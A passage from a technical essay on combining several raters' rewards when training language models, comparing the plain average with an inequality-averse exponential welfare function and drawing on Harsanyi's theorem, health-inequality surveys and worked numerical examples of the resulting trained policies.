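These marginal weights are positive and add up to 1. The ratio between two raters' weights is exp(α(r_i − r_j)), so when α is negative, a rater's weight relative to another's doubles for every 0.69/|α| points by which their rating is lower. For response A, rater 3 has 48 per cent of the weight at α = −0.1, 75 per cent at −0.3 and 99.5 per cent at −1. For response B, rater 3 has a third of the weight because all three ratings are equal. A weighted sum would give rater 3 the same weight for every response.

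There is a second way to see where these weights come from. Imagine a critic who wants to make a response look bad and may choose any weights p_1, …, p_n that add up to 1, but who must pay for departing from equal weights. For negative α, the collective reward is the lowest total the critic can reach:

W = minimum over p of [p_1 r_1 + … + p_n r_n + (1/|α|) · KL(p ‖ equal weights)].

KL is the same divergence that appears in the training objective. The critic's best choice is the set of marginal weights above. A small |α| penalizes unequal weights heavily and keeps W near the plain average, while a large one lets the critic concentrate weight on the worst-off rater. *Quantum Tilted Loss in Variational Optimization* (2026) explains that the same formula is used in mathematical finance as the entropic risk measure.

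### How far W can be from the lowest rating

For negative α, the worst-off rater has the largest term in the sum of exp(α r_i). The whole sum is at least as large as this term and at most n times as large. Dividing by n, taking logarithms and dividing by α, which reverses the inequalities, gives

min r_i ≤ W ≤ min r_i + (log n)/|α|.

With three raters and α = −1, W is never more than 1.10 above the lowest rating. Response A almost reaches this limit because its two satisfied raters add very little to the sum. As α goes to −∞, W approaches the lowest rating.

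When there are many raters, W can be far above the lowest rating. Suppose one person in a million rates a response −2 and everyone else rates it 4. At α = −1, the dissatisfied person has 403 times the marginal weight of any other individual, but the others are so numerous that W is still 3.9996. A negative α therefore gives no single rater a veto. The minimum rule would score the response −2, the same as if all million people had rated it −2.

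Leximin avoids that indifference by comparing the next-lowest ratings whenever the lowest ones tie. Park and colleagues call the limit of the exponential function "Leximin-based", which is true of its rankings but not of its values. For any two lists of ratings that are not reorderings of each other, the exponential function ranks them as leximin does once |α| is large enough, because shared ratings cancel and the lowest remaining rating dominates the sum. But no finite α gives the leximin ranking for every pair, because some differences in the lowest rating will be too small to outweigh the other ratings. For example, leximin ranks (0, 1, 1) above (−0.001, 5, 5), and the exponential function agrees only when α is about −6 or lower. If −0.001 were −0.000001 instead, α would have to be about −12 or lower.

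### The unit of α

The exponential function fails the rescaling axiom because α is measured per unit of reward. If k is a positive number and every rating is multiplied by k, the formula gives

W with parameter α on the new ratings = k · (W with parameter kα on the old ratings).

Multiplying all the ratings in the example by 0.1 and keeping α = −1 therefore gives 0.158 for A, 0.144 for C and 0.100 for B. These are the figures in the row for α = −0.1, divided by 10. A again ranks first, although it ranked last at α = −1 on the original scale.

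*A scalable optimization approach for equitable facility location* deals with this by splitting the parameter into two factors. The first adjusts for the units of the data, and the second, typically between 0.5 and 2 in size, sets the aversion to inequality. In reward modelling, the first factor would have to be the same for all responses to a prompt, since otherwise a different function would score each response.

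### Asking people about trade-offs

One way to choose α is to ask how large a loss for one person a gain for another could justify. The question that Fleurbaey and Zambrano pose about incomes, with one person becoming infinitely rich at another's expense, has a simple answer for the exponential function. Suppose that everyone rates a response y. A change would raise rater 2's rating without limit and lower rater 1's by L. As rater 2's rating grows, exp(α r_2) shrinks to 0, so the change breaks even in the limit when

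exp(α(y − L)) = 2 · exp(αy), or L = (log 2)/|α| ≈ 0.69/|α|.

If one rater gains without limit, the largest acceptable loss to another is 6.9 points at α = −0.1, 2.3 points at −0.3 and 0.69 points at −1. If two raters gain without limit, it rises to (log 3)/|α|. An α of about −0.35 limits the loss one rater can bear for the sake of one other to 2 points.

Fleurbaey and Zambrano also prove the converse. Among rules that add up the same function of each person's income, only the exponential ones make both limits constant for all incomes above some minimum. They regard this as a drawback for incomes, because a person with less than (log 2)/|α| could lose everything. This drawback matters less for a reward scale whose zero has no particular meaning. They conjecture that their question will elicit more aversion to inequality than the usual surveys do, because it draws attention to the person who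 loses.

In *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016) estimated the exponential parameter by asking people to choose between two government programmes. Programme A would add 7 years of healthy life for the richest fifth of the population and 3 for the poorest. Programme B would add 3 years for the richest and 8 for the poorest. Over seven questions, the researchers gradually reduced the poorest fifth's gain under B. The point at which respondents switched to A showed how much total health they would give up for equality. The median answer among 244 respondents corresponds to α = −0.15 per year of healthy life. Given the 12-year gap in healthy life between rich and poor, a small gain for the poorest fifth then counts about six times as much as the same gain for the richest.

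*Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US* (Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson, 2026) repeated the survey with Americans and found a similar median, about −0.13. The median respondent valued an extra half-year for the poorest fifth as highly as four years for the richest fifth. But few respondents were close to this median. The researchers excluded 525 people for inconsistent answers. Of the 440 whose answers were consistent, 132 chose programme A, which favoured the rich, in all seven questions, and 154 chose programme B every time. The last question offered both groups less under B than under A, so those 154 people violated monotonicity, and no value of α can represent their answers. Some of them may have repeated an answer without much thought.

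Results also vary between surveys. *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health*, a review of 15 studies, found evidence of aversion in eight, none in two and mixed results in five. Among the studies of rich and poor groups, one implied no extra weight for the worse-off and another implied a weight of 166. The study with the highest figure used face-to-face interviews, which Robson and colleagues suggest may encourage more egalitarian answers than online surveys.

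These uncertainties matter less if the decision is the same for a wide range of α. Robson and colleagues compare two ways to remind people about bowel cancer screening. Reminding everyone produces 4,000 healthy years per 100,000 people, and targeting the most deprived produces 3,850. Targeting becomes the better choice once the parameter's absolute value exceeds 0.12, so a health service only needs to decide whether its aversion to inequality is above or below that figure. For the three responses in the running example, the thresholds are −0.14 and −0.82.

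An α of −0.15 per year of life can't be applied directly to rating points, but a developer could carry over the ratio of weights. In response A, rater 3 is 6 points below the others. If that rater should count six times as much as each of them, α must be −(log 6)/6, or about −0.3, and C wins. However, the health surveys don't show that people would want the same ratio for a chatbot's answers as for the length of healthy life.

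### Choosing without knowing one's place

Another approach uses a veil of ignorance, the philosopher John Rawls's device of judging a society without knowing one's own place in it. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) used this device in an experiment with 300 people in the UK. Participants read descriptions of five imaginary lives, ranging from one with a beloved job and many friends to one of illness and constant loneliness, and rated each person's life satisfaction from 0 to 10. The median ratings were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

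Participants then took the role of a policymaker choosing between two policies. One would give everybody the same life, and the other would give some people a better life and the rest a worse one. The policy would also affect the participants, who did not know whether they would gain or lose. The risk of the worse life started at 1 in 2 and fell in steps, to as low as 1 in a million, until the participant accepted the unequal policy. Participants also made similar choices about medical risks that affected only themselves.

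Excluding choices that involved death, 87 per cent of participants were averse to inequality between people, 79 per cent were averse to risk for themselves, and 73 per cent were more averse to inequality than to personal risk. In the policy choices, the median participant gave a fall to the next worse life 6.1 times as much weight as a rise to the next better one, compared with 2.2 times for personal risks. Aversion to inequality was not significantly related to political views.

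Cooper and colleagues used these answers to calculate equal-rating equivalents for life satisfaction in the UK, where the average rating is 7.45. The policy choices gave 6.53 when the researchers averaged the participants' utility curves and 5.69 when they used the median curve. The personal choices gave 6.99 and 6.80, respectively. Part of the difference from 7.45 may come from people exaggerating very small risks. A typical correction for this reduces the four differences from 0.46–1.76 points to 0.30–0.74.

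The study did not assume the exponential function, but its figures can be used to estimate α. If neighbouring lives are 2 points apart, a constant α makes a fall exp(2|α|) times as important as a rise, so a ratio of 6.1 implies an α of about −0.9 per point. The median ratio was 6.1 at all three levels of life satisfaction tested without a risk of death, which is consistent with a constant α. This is weak support because the list of odds was so coarse that the nearest other possible ratios were 2.2 and 30.6.

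At α = −0.9, response B would win in the running example. But the result does not carry over directly to ratings of responses, because a point of life satisfaction describes a whole life. The worst life in the experiment was one of illness and isolation, whereas the worst response to a prompt may be a dull summary. A person who gets a bad answer may also get a good one next time, so inequality within single responses need not make anyone worse off over a month of use. The descriptions in the experiment also gave participants a common reference for the scale, which rewards fitted to comparisons lack. Most participants treated risks to themselves differently from inequality among others, so a developer would still have to decide which attitude α should express.

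Cooper and colleagues think AI systems that make decisions for large populations should be more cautious than the average suggests. They add that no system that needs such utilities should operate without human supervision.

### Should the aversion be constant?

The exponential function's trade-offs depend only on the differences between people's ratings, a property economists call constant absolute inequality aversion. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, chose this function for a proposed AI system that would increase people's power, meaning their ability to reach a wide range of possible goals. They measure power in bits. Someone who can freely choose among k goals has log₂ k bits, so one bit is a choice between two goals. The system counts each person with power w as −2^(−ξw), which corresponds to α = −0.69ξ per bit.

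Part of their reason is mathematical. Because bits are logarithms, constant aversion to differences in bits is the same as constant aversion to ratios between the numbers of goals people can reach. They also want the system's decisions to stay the same when a new uncertainty reduces everyone's chance of reaching every goal by the same factor. Measured in bits, that factor shifts everyone's value by the same amount, which doesn't change how the exponential function ranks the options.

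Heitzig and Potham set ξ to 1 to protect a person's last choice. At that value, no gain to one other person who already has at least one bit can justify reducing someone from one bit to none. This is Fleurbaey and Zambrano's limit again, since (log 2)/|α| is now exactly one bit. With two beneficiaries the limit rises to 1.58 bits, so the protection fails. If three people have one bit each, raising two of them above two bits outweighs taking away the third person's last choice. Preventing that would require a larger ξ. Heitzig and Potham can at least argue about ξ in terms of choices, because a bit has a meaning of its own, while a point of reward has none until someone defines it.

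Echenique and colleagues, who would let aversion vary with the general level of welfare, work through the allocation of ventilators, where each person's outcome is a probability of survival. In their simplest rule, welfare v satisfies

v = (1 − v) · average + v · minimum, which gives v = average / (1 + average − minimum).

Some welfare functions give the minimum more weight as welfare rises. Under one such function, survival probabilities of (0.9, 0.5) score 0.58 and (0.6, 0.6) score 0.60, so the equal outcome ranks higher. After 0.45 is subtracted from every probability, the unequal outcome scores 0.21 and the equal one 0.15, which reverses the ranking. The exponential function would give the same ranking in both cases.

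Welfare appears on both sides of the equation because the choice of rule affects welfare, and welfare determines which rule is right. If a hospital switched from the minimum to the average whenever welfare fell below a threshold, an allocation chosen by the average could raise welfare above the threshold, and the average would no longer be the right rule. Other rules instead favour the worst off in bad times. As an example, Echenique and colleagues cite governments that protected vulnerable pupils when education budgets came under pressure.

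Both kinds of rule depend on people's absolute level of well-being, which a reward model fitted to comparisons cannot provide. Constant aversion is therefore the more practical assumption for such rewards, even for someone who finds varying aversion fairer.

### Large gains for many and small gains for one

Critics of strong inequality aversion object that it sacrifices large gains for many people to secure a small gain for one. The exponential function can do this. Suppose 99 raters give one response a 5 and the remaining rater gives it a 0. A second response gets a 2 from each of the 99 and a 0.1 from the remaining rater. At α = −3 the second response scores higher, although the 99 ratings are lower by 297 points in total and the remaining rating is only 0.1 higher.

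A rule that limits how much one person can lose for another's gain must give some large gains little weight. Under the plain average, a large enough gain for one person justifies any loss for another. Fleurbaey and Zambrano show that a rule that adds up a function of each person's income can prevent this only if there is an upper limit to what one person can contribute to the total. Once a person is close to that limit, even a large further gain adds very little.

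The number of people who gain still matters. If all raters start with equal ratings, unlimited gains for k others can outweigh a loss of up to log(k + 1)/|α| for one rater. At α = −1, this limit is 0.69 points when one other person gains, 4.6 when a hundred do and 13.8 when a million do.

The objection is therefore strongest against extreme values of α. In the example of 100 raters, the second response already loses at α = −1, with a collective reward of 1.94 against 4.09, and at α = −0.3, with 1.97 against 4.89. Extreme values also make the outcome depend heavily on whether the lowest rating is sincere and accurately estimated. A developer can guard against both problems by working through cases like this one on the reward model's own scale before choosing α.

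## Uncertain outcomes: the argument for the weighted sum and the effect on trained models

The examples so far have treated each response as something the raters are certain to receive. A language model normally samples its answer, so the same prompt can produce different responses on different occasions. A policy that gives response A half the time and B the other half is therefore a lottery, and the three raters of the running example would expect 2.5, 2.5 and −0.5 from it. In general, rater i's expected reward under a policy π is

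E_i(π) = sum over all responses y of π(y) · r_i(y).

The best-known argument for the weighted sum starts from how people rank lotteries over outcomes. The exponential function can give a lower score to a lottery that every rater prefers, and keeping or dropping its outer logarithm can change the resulting policy.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived the weighted sum from premises about risk. In a slightly strengthened form that later writers use, there are three:

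1. Each rater's ranking of lotteries obeys expected utility theory.
2. The collective ranking of lotteries obeys it too.
3. If every rater finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the collective ranking, and if some rater also strictly prefers it, the collective ranking puts it strictly higher.

Expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, rests mainly on continuity and on an axiom called independence. Mixing the same third lottery s into both p and q, in the same proportion, must not change their order:

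p ≽ q exactly when λp + (1 − λ)s ≽ λq + (1 − λ)s, for any λ above 0 and up to 1.

Anyone whose ranking meets these axioms ranks lotteries by the average of some utility, and the ranking determines that utility except for its unit and zero point. Let us assume for now that the individual rewards r_i are these utilities. Harsanyi's conclusion is that the collective ranking orders policies by

w_1 E_1(π) + … + w_n E_n(π), with every w_i positive.

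An example with two raters and four responses shows why. Response O has rewards (0, 0), X has (1, 0), Y has (0, 1) and Z has (3, −1). By the second premise, the collective ranking has its own utility V, and we can set V(O) = 0. Write w_1 for V(X) and w_2 for V(Y). Both are positive by the third premise, because X and Y each give one rater a higher reward than O does and give the other rater the same reward.

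To find V(Z), compare two lotteries. The first gives Z and Y a probability of 1/4 each and O a probability of 1/2. The second gives X a probability of 3/4 and O a probability of 1/4. Rater 1 expects 3/4 from either lottery and rater 2 expects 0 from either, so both are indifferent and the collective ranking must be indifferent as well:

¼ V(Z) + ¼ w_2 = ¾ w_1, so V(Z) = 3w_1 − w_2.

This is the weighted sum of Z's rewards, and the same method works for any other response. By unanimity, the collective utility of a lottery depends only on the raters' expected rewards. Mixing two lotteries averages their expected rewards and their collective utilities in the same proportion, so collective utility must be a linear function of the expected rewards, plus a constant.

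The proof uses neither separability nor any axiom about shifts, which carried the earlier derivation. But d’Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem*, show that the two routes are closely related. They consider a collective ranking that depends only on lists of utilities, and apply independence to the lists themselves. Since r is halfway between 2r and a list of zeros, independence implies that r ≽ s exactly when 2r ≽ 2s. Mixing 2r and 2s half and half with a third list 2c then gives

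r ≽ s exactly when r + c ≽ s + c,

where c may contain a different constant for each rater. Independence therefore forces the collective ranking to ignore where each rater's scale has its zero. The exponential function cannot do so, because it needs to know who is worse off.

### What the theorem leaves open about the weights

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. His original premise required only that the collective ranking place two lotteries equally whenever every rater is indifferent between them. D'Aspremont and Mongin note that this permits zero or even negative weights, which the stronger third premise excludes. The weights may also not be unique. For example, if raters 1 and 2 give every response the same reward, only w_1 + w_2 affects the ranking. The weights are unique only if, for each rater, there is a pair of lotteries between which that rater alone is not indifferent.

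The weights also depend on the units of the utilities, since doubling rater 1's scale and halving w_1 leaves the ranking unchanged. Amartya Sen objected that a formula whose weights change with the utilities it combines is not really utilitarian. D'Aspremont and Mongin respond by allowing the utility functions to vary while holding the underlying preferences fixed. This lets them state a symmetry axiom that implies equal weights. But that axiom means little unless we know how one rater's unit relates to another's.

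In his 1991 chapter *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, John Weymark therefore describes Harsanyi's results as axiomatisations of "weighted utilitarian" rules. The philosopher Greaves accepts this criticism in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, although she defends Harsanyi on other points. So a developer who cites the theorem to support the plain average needs a separate argument for equal weights.

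### Are these utilities a measure of how good a response is?

Sen and Weymark also raised the deeper objection that the utilities in the theorem come from choices between lotteries and may not measure how well off a person is. For example, a rater might consider three responses worth 0, 1 and 4, and be indifferent between the middle one for certain and an even chance of the other two. Her utilities for lotteries are then 0, 1 and 2, the square roots of those values. Harsanyi's theorem concerns the sum of the square roots. If all raters are like her, the resulting rule favours people who are badly served, because a gain from 0 to 1 counts as much as a gain from 1 to 4.

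Sen held that lottery utilities can be used to predict choices under uncertainty without having to be used in every discussion of welfare. Harsanyi replied that someone who evaluates policies by adding up these utilities but refuses to call them welfare is still a utilitarian. Greaves thinks they disagreed about what gives a number meaning. Harsanyi may have required a procedure for measuring it, such as observing choices between lotteries, whereas Sen accepted introspection about how large a gain feels.

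Greaves thinks neither view is tenable. She argues that words like "well-being" had no exact numerical meaning before decision theory. People could say that one life was better than another, but not whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another. In her view, Harsanyi was therefore free to pick a scale that made the question precise, and she calls the dispute over whether his scale measures "real" welfare "a semantic storm in a teacup".

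This reply works less well for reward models, because training already sets the scale of their rewards. Bradley-Terry training infers the size of a reward gap from how consistently a rater chooses one response over another. A rater can consistently prefer a slightly better response and still dislike gambling on the difference, so the fitted rewards may not match the rater's utilities over lotteries. A developer could check by offering raters a choice between a sure middling response and a coin flip between a good one and a bad one. *The Sign Estimator* uses Harsanyi's theorem to justify the population average as the target of reward learning, but acknowledges in a footnote that its utilities describe sure outcomes, while the theorem's describe lotteries.

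The distinction even allows Harsanyi's theorem to support a version of the exponential function. If every rater's lottery utility is (exp(α r_i) − 1)/α, their sum is the exponential function without its outer logarithm, and α represents the raters' own dislike of risk. In the life-satisfaction experiment by Cooper and colleagues, the median choice between policies implied an α of about −0.9, but the median choice about personal risks implied only about −0.4. These results suggest that the theorem could justify only the smaller aversion, which is the one implied by choices about personal risks.

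In a second argument, Harsanyi denied that there should be any such difference. He imagined an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in society and who obeys expected utility theory. Greaves explains that such an observer ranks outcomes by the sum of people's utilities. The observer treats inequality between people as a personal risk, which most of Cooper and colleagues' participants evidently did not do.

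### When every rater prefers the lottery

Now let the rewards be the raters' lottery utilities again, so that each rater wants the highest expected reward. Two raters face three responses:

| Response | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Plain average | Exponential, α = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | −1 | 1 | −0.33 |
| Q | −1 | 3 | 1 | −0.33 |
| S | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An even lottery over P and Q gives each rater an expected reward of 1, whereas S gives each of them 0.5, so both raters prefer the lottery. But if the exponential function scores each response and training maximises the average score, training favours S, which scores 0.5, over the lottery, which averages −0.33.

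The difference also affects the trained model. With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, training on the plain average gives S a probability of 0.3 per cent, and each rater's expected reward is almost exactly 1. Training on the exponential reward gives S a probability of 99.9 per cent, and each rater's expected reward is 0.50, so both are worse off by their own standards.

Harsanyi's theorem extends this result beyond the chosen numbers. Any rule that scores each response and then averages the scores satisfies the second premise, with the score as the collective utility. So if the responses are varied enough, the rule must either be a weighted sum or contradict the raters' unanimous preference between some lotteries. Moving α closer to 0 reduces the conflict but does not remove it. In this example, the exponential function ranks the lottery higher only when α is between 0 and about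 −0.25.

One standard objection to deferring to unanimous preferences is weak here. As Greaves reports, Mongin and d'Aspremont argued in 1998 that people's tastes deserve deference but their factual beliefs do not. Raters could all prefer the same lottery only because they disagree about its probabilities. For a language model, the policy fixes the probabilities of the responses, so raters have little room to disagree about them.

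### Fairness before the draw and after it

The economist Peter Diamond disputed Harsanyi's second premise in a 1967 comment. In his example, one action always gives person 1 a reward of 1 and person 2 a reward of 0. Another action uses a fair coin to decide which of them gets the 1. The rewards sum to 1 in every case, so Harsanyi's rule treats the actions as equally good. Diamond thought the coin flip was better because it gives person 2 a fair chance.

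This preference contradicts independence, which implies that if (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good, an even mixture of the two is as good as either. Every rule that averages the scores of individual responses also treats the mixture this way, so the exponential function in its usual role does not produce Diamond's preference either. At α = −1, it gives both (1, 0) and (0, 1) a score of 0.38, so the coin flip also scores 0.38.

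A defender of independence can answer that the preference for a coin flip is unstable. Once the coin favours person 1, the outcome is (1, 0), which Diamond considered worse than a coin flip, so the same preference seems to call for another toss. Tossing again would be absurd for a one-off decision such as allocating an organ. But a model that samples a new response each time does toss again, and over many conversations each person gets what they wanted about half the time.

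Marc Fleurbaey's *Assessing Risky Social Situations* (2010) keeps the second premise and restricts the third. It requires the collective ranking to follow unanimous preferences about a risk only if each possible outcome would leave everyone equally well off. It also requires that replacing each possible outcome of a lottery with an equally good one leave the lottery equally good.

Together these conditions determine how to rank lotteries. Replacing the unequal ratings in each outcome with their equal-rating equivalent doesn't change how good the lottery is, and it gives all raters the same lottery over ratings. They all prefer whichever of these lotteries has the higher expected rating, so the collective ranking must do the same. Lotteries are therefore ranked by the average of their equal-rating equivalents, which is how training ranks them when it uses the exponential function W as the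 reward for each response.

Fleurbaey bases his case for overruling unanimity elsewhere on what the evaluator knows. Before the draw between P and Q, each rater can hope to get 3, but the evaluator already knows that one will get 3 and the other −1. Under symmetry, it does not matter which rater gets which. The group therefore faces no uncertainty about its distribution of rewards, and the rater who ends up with −1 would have preferred S. Greaves mentions a later paper in which Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve develop this idea. They argue that one should decide as one would with full information, and that this conflicts with unanimity over lotteries if one also accepts the transfer principle.

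The argument is persuasive when a single sampled response can decide what happens to a person. If someone asks a model once whether a chest pain needs urgent attention, a bad answer may do harm that later good answers cannot repair. The argument is weaker for someone who uses the model every day to edit emails, because no one consistently loses out in a way that the average would hide.

### Combining rewards for each response or for the whole policy

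One can also respect unanimity by applying the exponential function later. Instead of scoring every response and averaging the scores, the developer first works out each rater's expected reward and then combines those:

- Response level: the average under π of W(r_1(y), …, r_n(y)).
- Policy level: W(E_1(π), …, E_n(π)).

For a weighted sum, the policy-level and response-level values are identical, because averaging over responses and adding over raters can happen in either order. For the exponential function with negative α, the policy-level value is usually higher than the response-level value and never lower. The even lottery over P and Q gives each rater an expected value of 1, so its policy-level value is 1, above the 0.5 for S. The value of Diamond's coin flip rises from 0.38 at the response level to 0.50 at the policy level. Policy-level aggregation satisfies the third premise but violates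 the second, since it can prefer a mixture of two equally good responses to either one.

Applying the exponential function at the policy level, to each party's expected reward, also changes what counts as a compromise. In an example by Zhong and colleagues, three possible responses give two parties rewards of (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The function scores (½, ½) highest when it is applied to each response. At the policy level, alternating between the two extremes scores just as high because each party still expects ½. Someone who wants every answer to be acceptable to both parties would find this unsatisfactory.

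Park and colleagues apply their rule at the response level: their algorithm combines the rewards for each output first and then takes the expectation. Hall and colleagues, who study automated systems that make repeated decisions, separate a further question from this one, namely whether to judge each decision alone or a person's total over time. In their example, a controller assigns a task to two agents, twice. It can give the whole task to one agent at a cost of 10, or split it at a cost of 8 to each. The goal is to minimise the cost of whoever is worst off. The following costs, of which lower is better, result from the four ways of applying that goal:

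| Assignment | Each round, expected costs | Each round, actual costs | Totals, expected costs | Totals, actual costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split both times | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Agent 1, then agent 2 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Coin flip each round | 10 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Coin flip for who goes first | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Scoring every response separately corresponds to the column for actual costs in each round. It is the only method that recommends splitting the task, even though splitting costs each agent 16 and taking turns would cost each of them 10. Hall and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation of a transit operator dividing spare buses between a city and a suburb for a week. Their rule protected whichever zone benefited less, and applying it to each day's actual outcome left both zones with lower total benefits than the other methods did.

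Methods that use expected costs have the opposite weakness. In the simulation, they came close to equality in a typical week but left a large gap between the zones in a week when city demand was high every day. Using actual totals avoided most of this gap, because the controller kept track of past outcomes and compensated the zone that had fallen behind. To do the same, a language model would need a record of how well it had served each person.

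Compensation planned for later can also fail to arrive. In another of Hall and colleagues' examples, a controller plans the energy supply of several households, giving one household no grid energy at first and making up for it later. But it makes a new plan at every step and carries out only the beginning of each one, so that household might never get its energy. Similarly, a developer who relies on good and bad answers averaging out should check that they do for each group of users before the next model replaces the current one.

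Aggregating expected rewards seems better for a system that people use often and for minor tasks, because it avoids policies that all raters consider worse. The response-level rule is easier to defend for rare questions with serious consequences. It is also practical, because existing training algorithms can use W as an ordinary reward.

### The outer logarithm changes choices between lotteries

Response-level aggregation leaves another decision open. Without its outer logarithm, the exponential function is

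F = [average of exp(α r_i) − 1] / α.

F and W rank sure responses alike, but their averages can rank lotteries differently. Consider a response that every rater rates 0, and an even lottery over one that everybody rates 2 and one that everybody rates −1.5. At α = −1:

| Common rating | W | F |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| −1.5 | −1.50 | −3.48 |
| Even lottery over 2 and −1.5 | 0.25 | −1.31 |

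The lottery scores higher than the sure 0 with the logarithm and lower without it. No outcome involves inequality and every rater prefers the lottery, so F's ranking contradicts the raters' unanimous preference even in the case where Fleurbaey wanted to follow it. F is averse to risk for the group as a whole, as well as to inequality between raters.

W has its own drawback because it loses separability when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one response gives rater 1 a sure reward of 0, another gives rater 1 an even chance of 2 or −1.5, and both give rater 2 the same reward c. With c = 0, the average of W is −0.22 for the uncertain response and 0 for the sure one. With c = 5, it is 0.92 for the uncertain response and 0.69 for the sure one. Changing c therefore reverses which response scores higher, even though the choice between them doesn't affect rater 2. This cannot happen with F, because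 it adds up a separate term for each rater and rater 2's term is the same for both responses.

The choice of form therefore depends on whether it matters more to follow raters' preferences when they share the same fate or to ignore raters who have no stake in the outcome. A weighted sum does both, as one would expect from Harsanyi's theorem.

Hall and colleagues describe a similar effect with the Nash product, which multiplies people's gains over a fallback outcome. The product and its logarithm select the same option in a single decision, but they can lead to different plans when the controller adds them up over time. Park and colleagues treat the two forms of the exponential function as having the same optimal policy. This is correct if the policy can put all its probability on the best response, but a KL penalty prevents that.

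### The policies that training produces

With a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β). Inserting the weighted sum gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(w_1 r_1(y)/β) · … · exp(w_n r_n(y)/β).

Each rater contributes one factor to the combined policy. If the weights add up to 1, the combined policy is a weighted geometric mean of the policies that would be best for each rater alone. Rater i's own optimum is π_i(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r_i(y)/β), and the combined policy is proportional to π_1(y)^(w_1) · … · π_n(y)^(w_n).

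For the exponential function with its logarithm, the factor is

exp(W/β) = exp((1/(αβ)) · log[average of exp(α r_i(y))]),

and since the exponential undoes the logarithm,

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · [average of exp(α r_i(y))]^(1/(αβ)).

The expression after π_ref(y) is a power mean of the raters' factors exp(r_i(y)/β), with exponent αβ. As αβ approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the equal-weight case of the previous formula. At αβ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as αβ goes to −∞ it approaches the smallest factor. The product αβ has no unit. Multiplying all rewards and β by 10 while dividing α by 10 leaves both αβ and the policy unchanged.

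A single strong objection has very different effects under the two formulas. Suppose 99 raters give a response 0 and one gives it −20, while all 100 give a second response 0. At β = 0.5, the plain average reduces the first response's probability relative to the second's by a third. The exponential function with α = −1 divides that relative probability by about 24 trillion.

Without the logarithm, the optimal policy is

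π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(F(y)/β).

Here the ratings appear inside two exponentials. For negative α, F can never exceed 1/|α|, but it falls very steeply for low ratings. Suppose α = −1, β = 0.1 and all raters agree on every response. If they rate one response 5 and another 3, training with W multiplies the odds of the better one by exp(20), or about 485 million, while training with F multiplies them by only 1.5. If the ratings are −3 and −5 instead, W gives the same factor, but F gives one with more than 500 digits. *The Sign Estimator* states more generally that two reward functions can rank all responses the same way and still lead to different families of trained policies.

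F also loses the invariance to common shifts when training includes a KL penalty. Adding t to every reward multiplies all differences in F by exp(αt), which has the same effect on the policy as dividing β by exp(αt). At α = −1, adding 2 points to every reward is equivalent to making the KL penalty 7.4 times as strong. Comparisons between responses do not determine where zero lies, so with F, how much the model changes would depend on an arbitrary constant. With W, the shift multiplies every factor by the same number, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. This invariance is a strong reason to keep the logarithm.

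Policy-level aggregation requires one more derivation, since its objective is not the average of a fixed reward. The objective is W(E_1(π), …, E_n(π)) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). Raising the probability of y slightly changes each E_i in proportion to r_i(y), and each E_i affects W through its marginal weight. Setting the net benefit equal across responses gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp([m_1 r_1(y) + … + m_n r_n(y)]/β), where m_i = exp(α E_i(π)) / [exp(α E_1(π)) + … + exp(α E_n(π))].

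This is the optimal policy for a weighted sum whose weights depend on how well the policy itself serves each rater. A developer could start with equal weights, train, measure each rater's expected reward, give more weight to the raters who fare worst, and repeat until the weights stop changing. For negative α, there is only one optimum.

The table shows how much the four methods differ on the original three responses. It assumes equal reference probabilities, β = 0.5 and, for the exponential methods, α = −1.

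| Method | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Expected rewards of raters 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 66.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% | 3.36, 3.24, −1.24 |
| W for each response | 1.2% | 54.2% | 44.6% | 1.70, 1.48, 0.52 |
| F for each response | 0.8% | 51.5% | 47.7% | 1.74, 1.50, 0.50 |
| W for expected rewards | 8.9% | 55.7% | 35.4% | 1.80, 1.62, 0.38 |

W and F give similar policies here only because of where the zero point is. Adding 2 to every reward changes A's probability under F to 22 per cent but leaves the probabilities in the other three rows unchanged. Applying W to expected rewards gives A a larger share than applying it to each response, because an occasional A lowers rater 3's expected reward only slightly and raises the other two raters' a great deal. In the expected-reward policy, rater 3 has 65 per cent of the weight, compared with a third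 under the plain average.

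## What each function assumes when it compares one person's ratings with another's

Every calculation so far has treated a 4 from rater 1 and a 4 from rater 3 as equal. Suppose rater 3 is a harsh marker, who gives −2 to an answer that the other two would rate 3. Adding 5 to each of rater 3's ratings puts them on the others' scale. Response A's ratings are then 4, 4 and 3, so it serves nobody badly. Or suppose rater 3 uses only a narrow part of the scale, so that one of their points is worth five of anybody else's. Rater 3's −2 for A then represents a much more serious objection than a −2 from either of the others would.

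The table gives the collective rewards after each correction. Its last row covers the opposite case, in which rater 3 spreads their ratings too widely.

| Change to rater 3's scale | Plain average | Exponential, α = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | A 2.00, C 1.50, B 1.00 | B 1.00, C 0.90, A −0.91 |
| Add 5 | A 3.67, C 3.17, B 2.67 | A 3.55, C 2.59, B 1.40 |
| Multiply by 5 | B 2.33, C 1.50, A −0.67 | B 1.40, C 0.90, A −8.90 |
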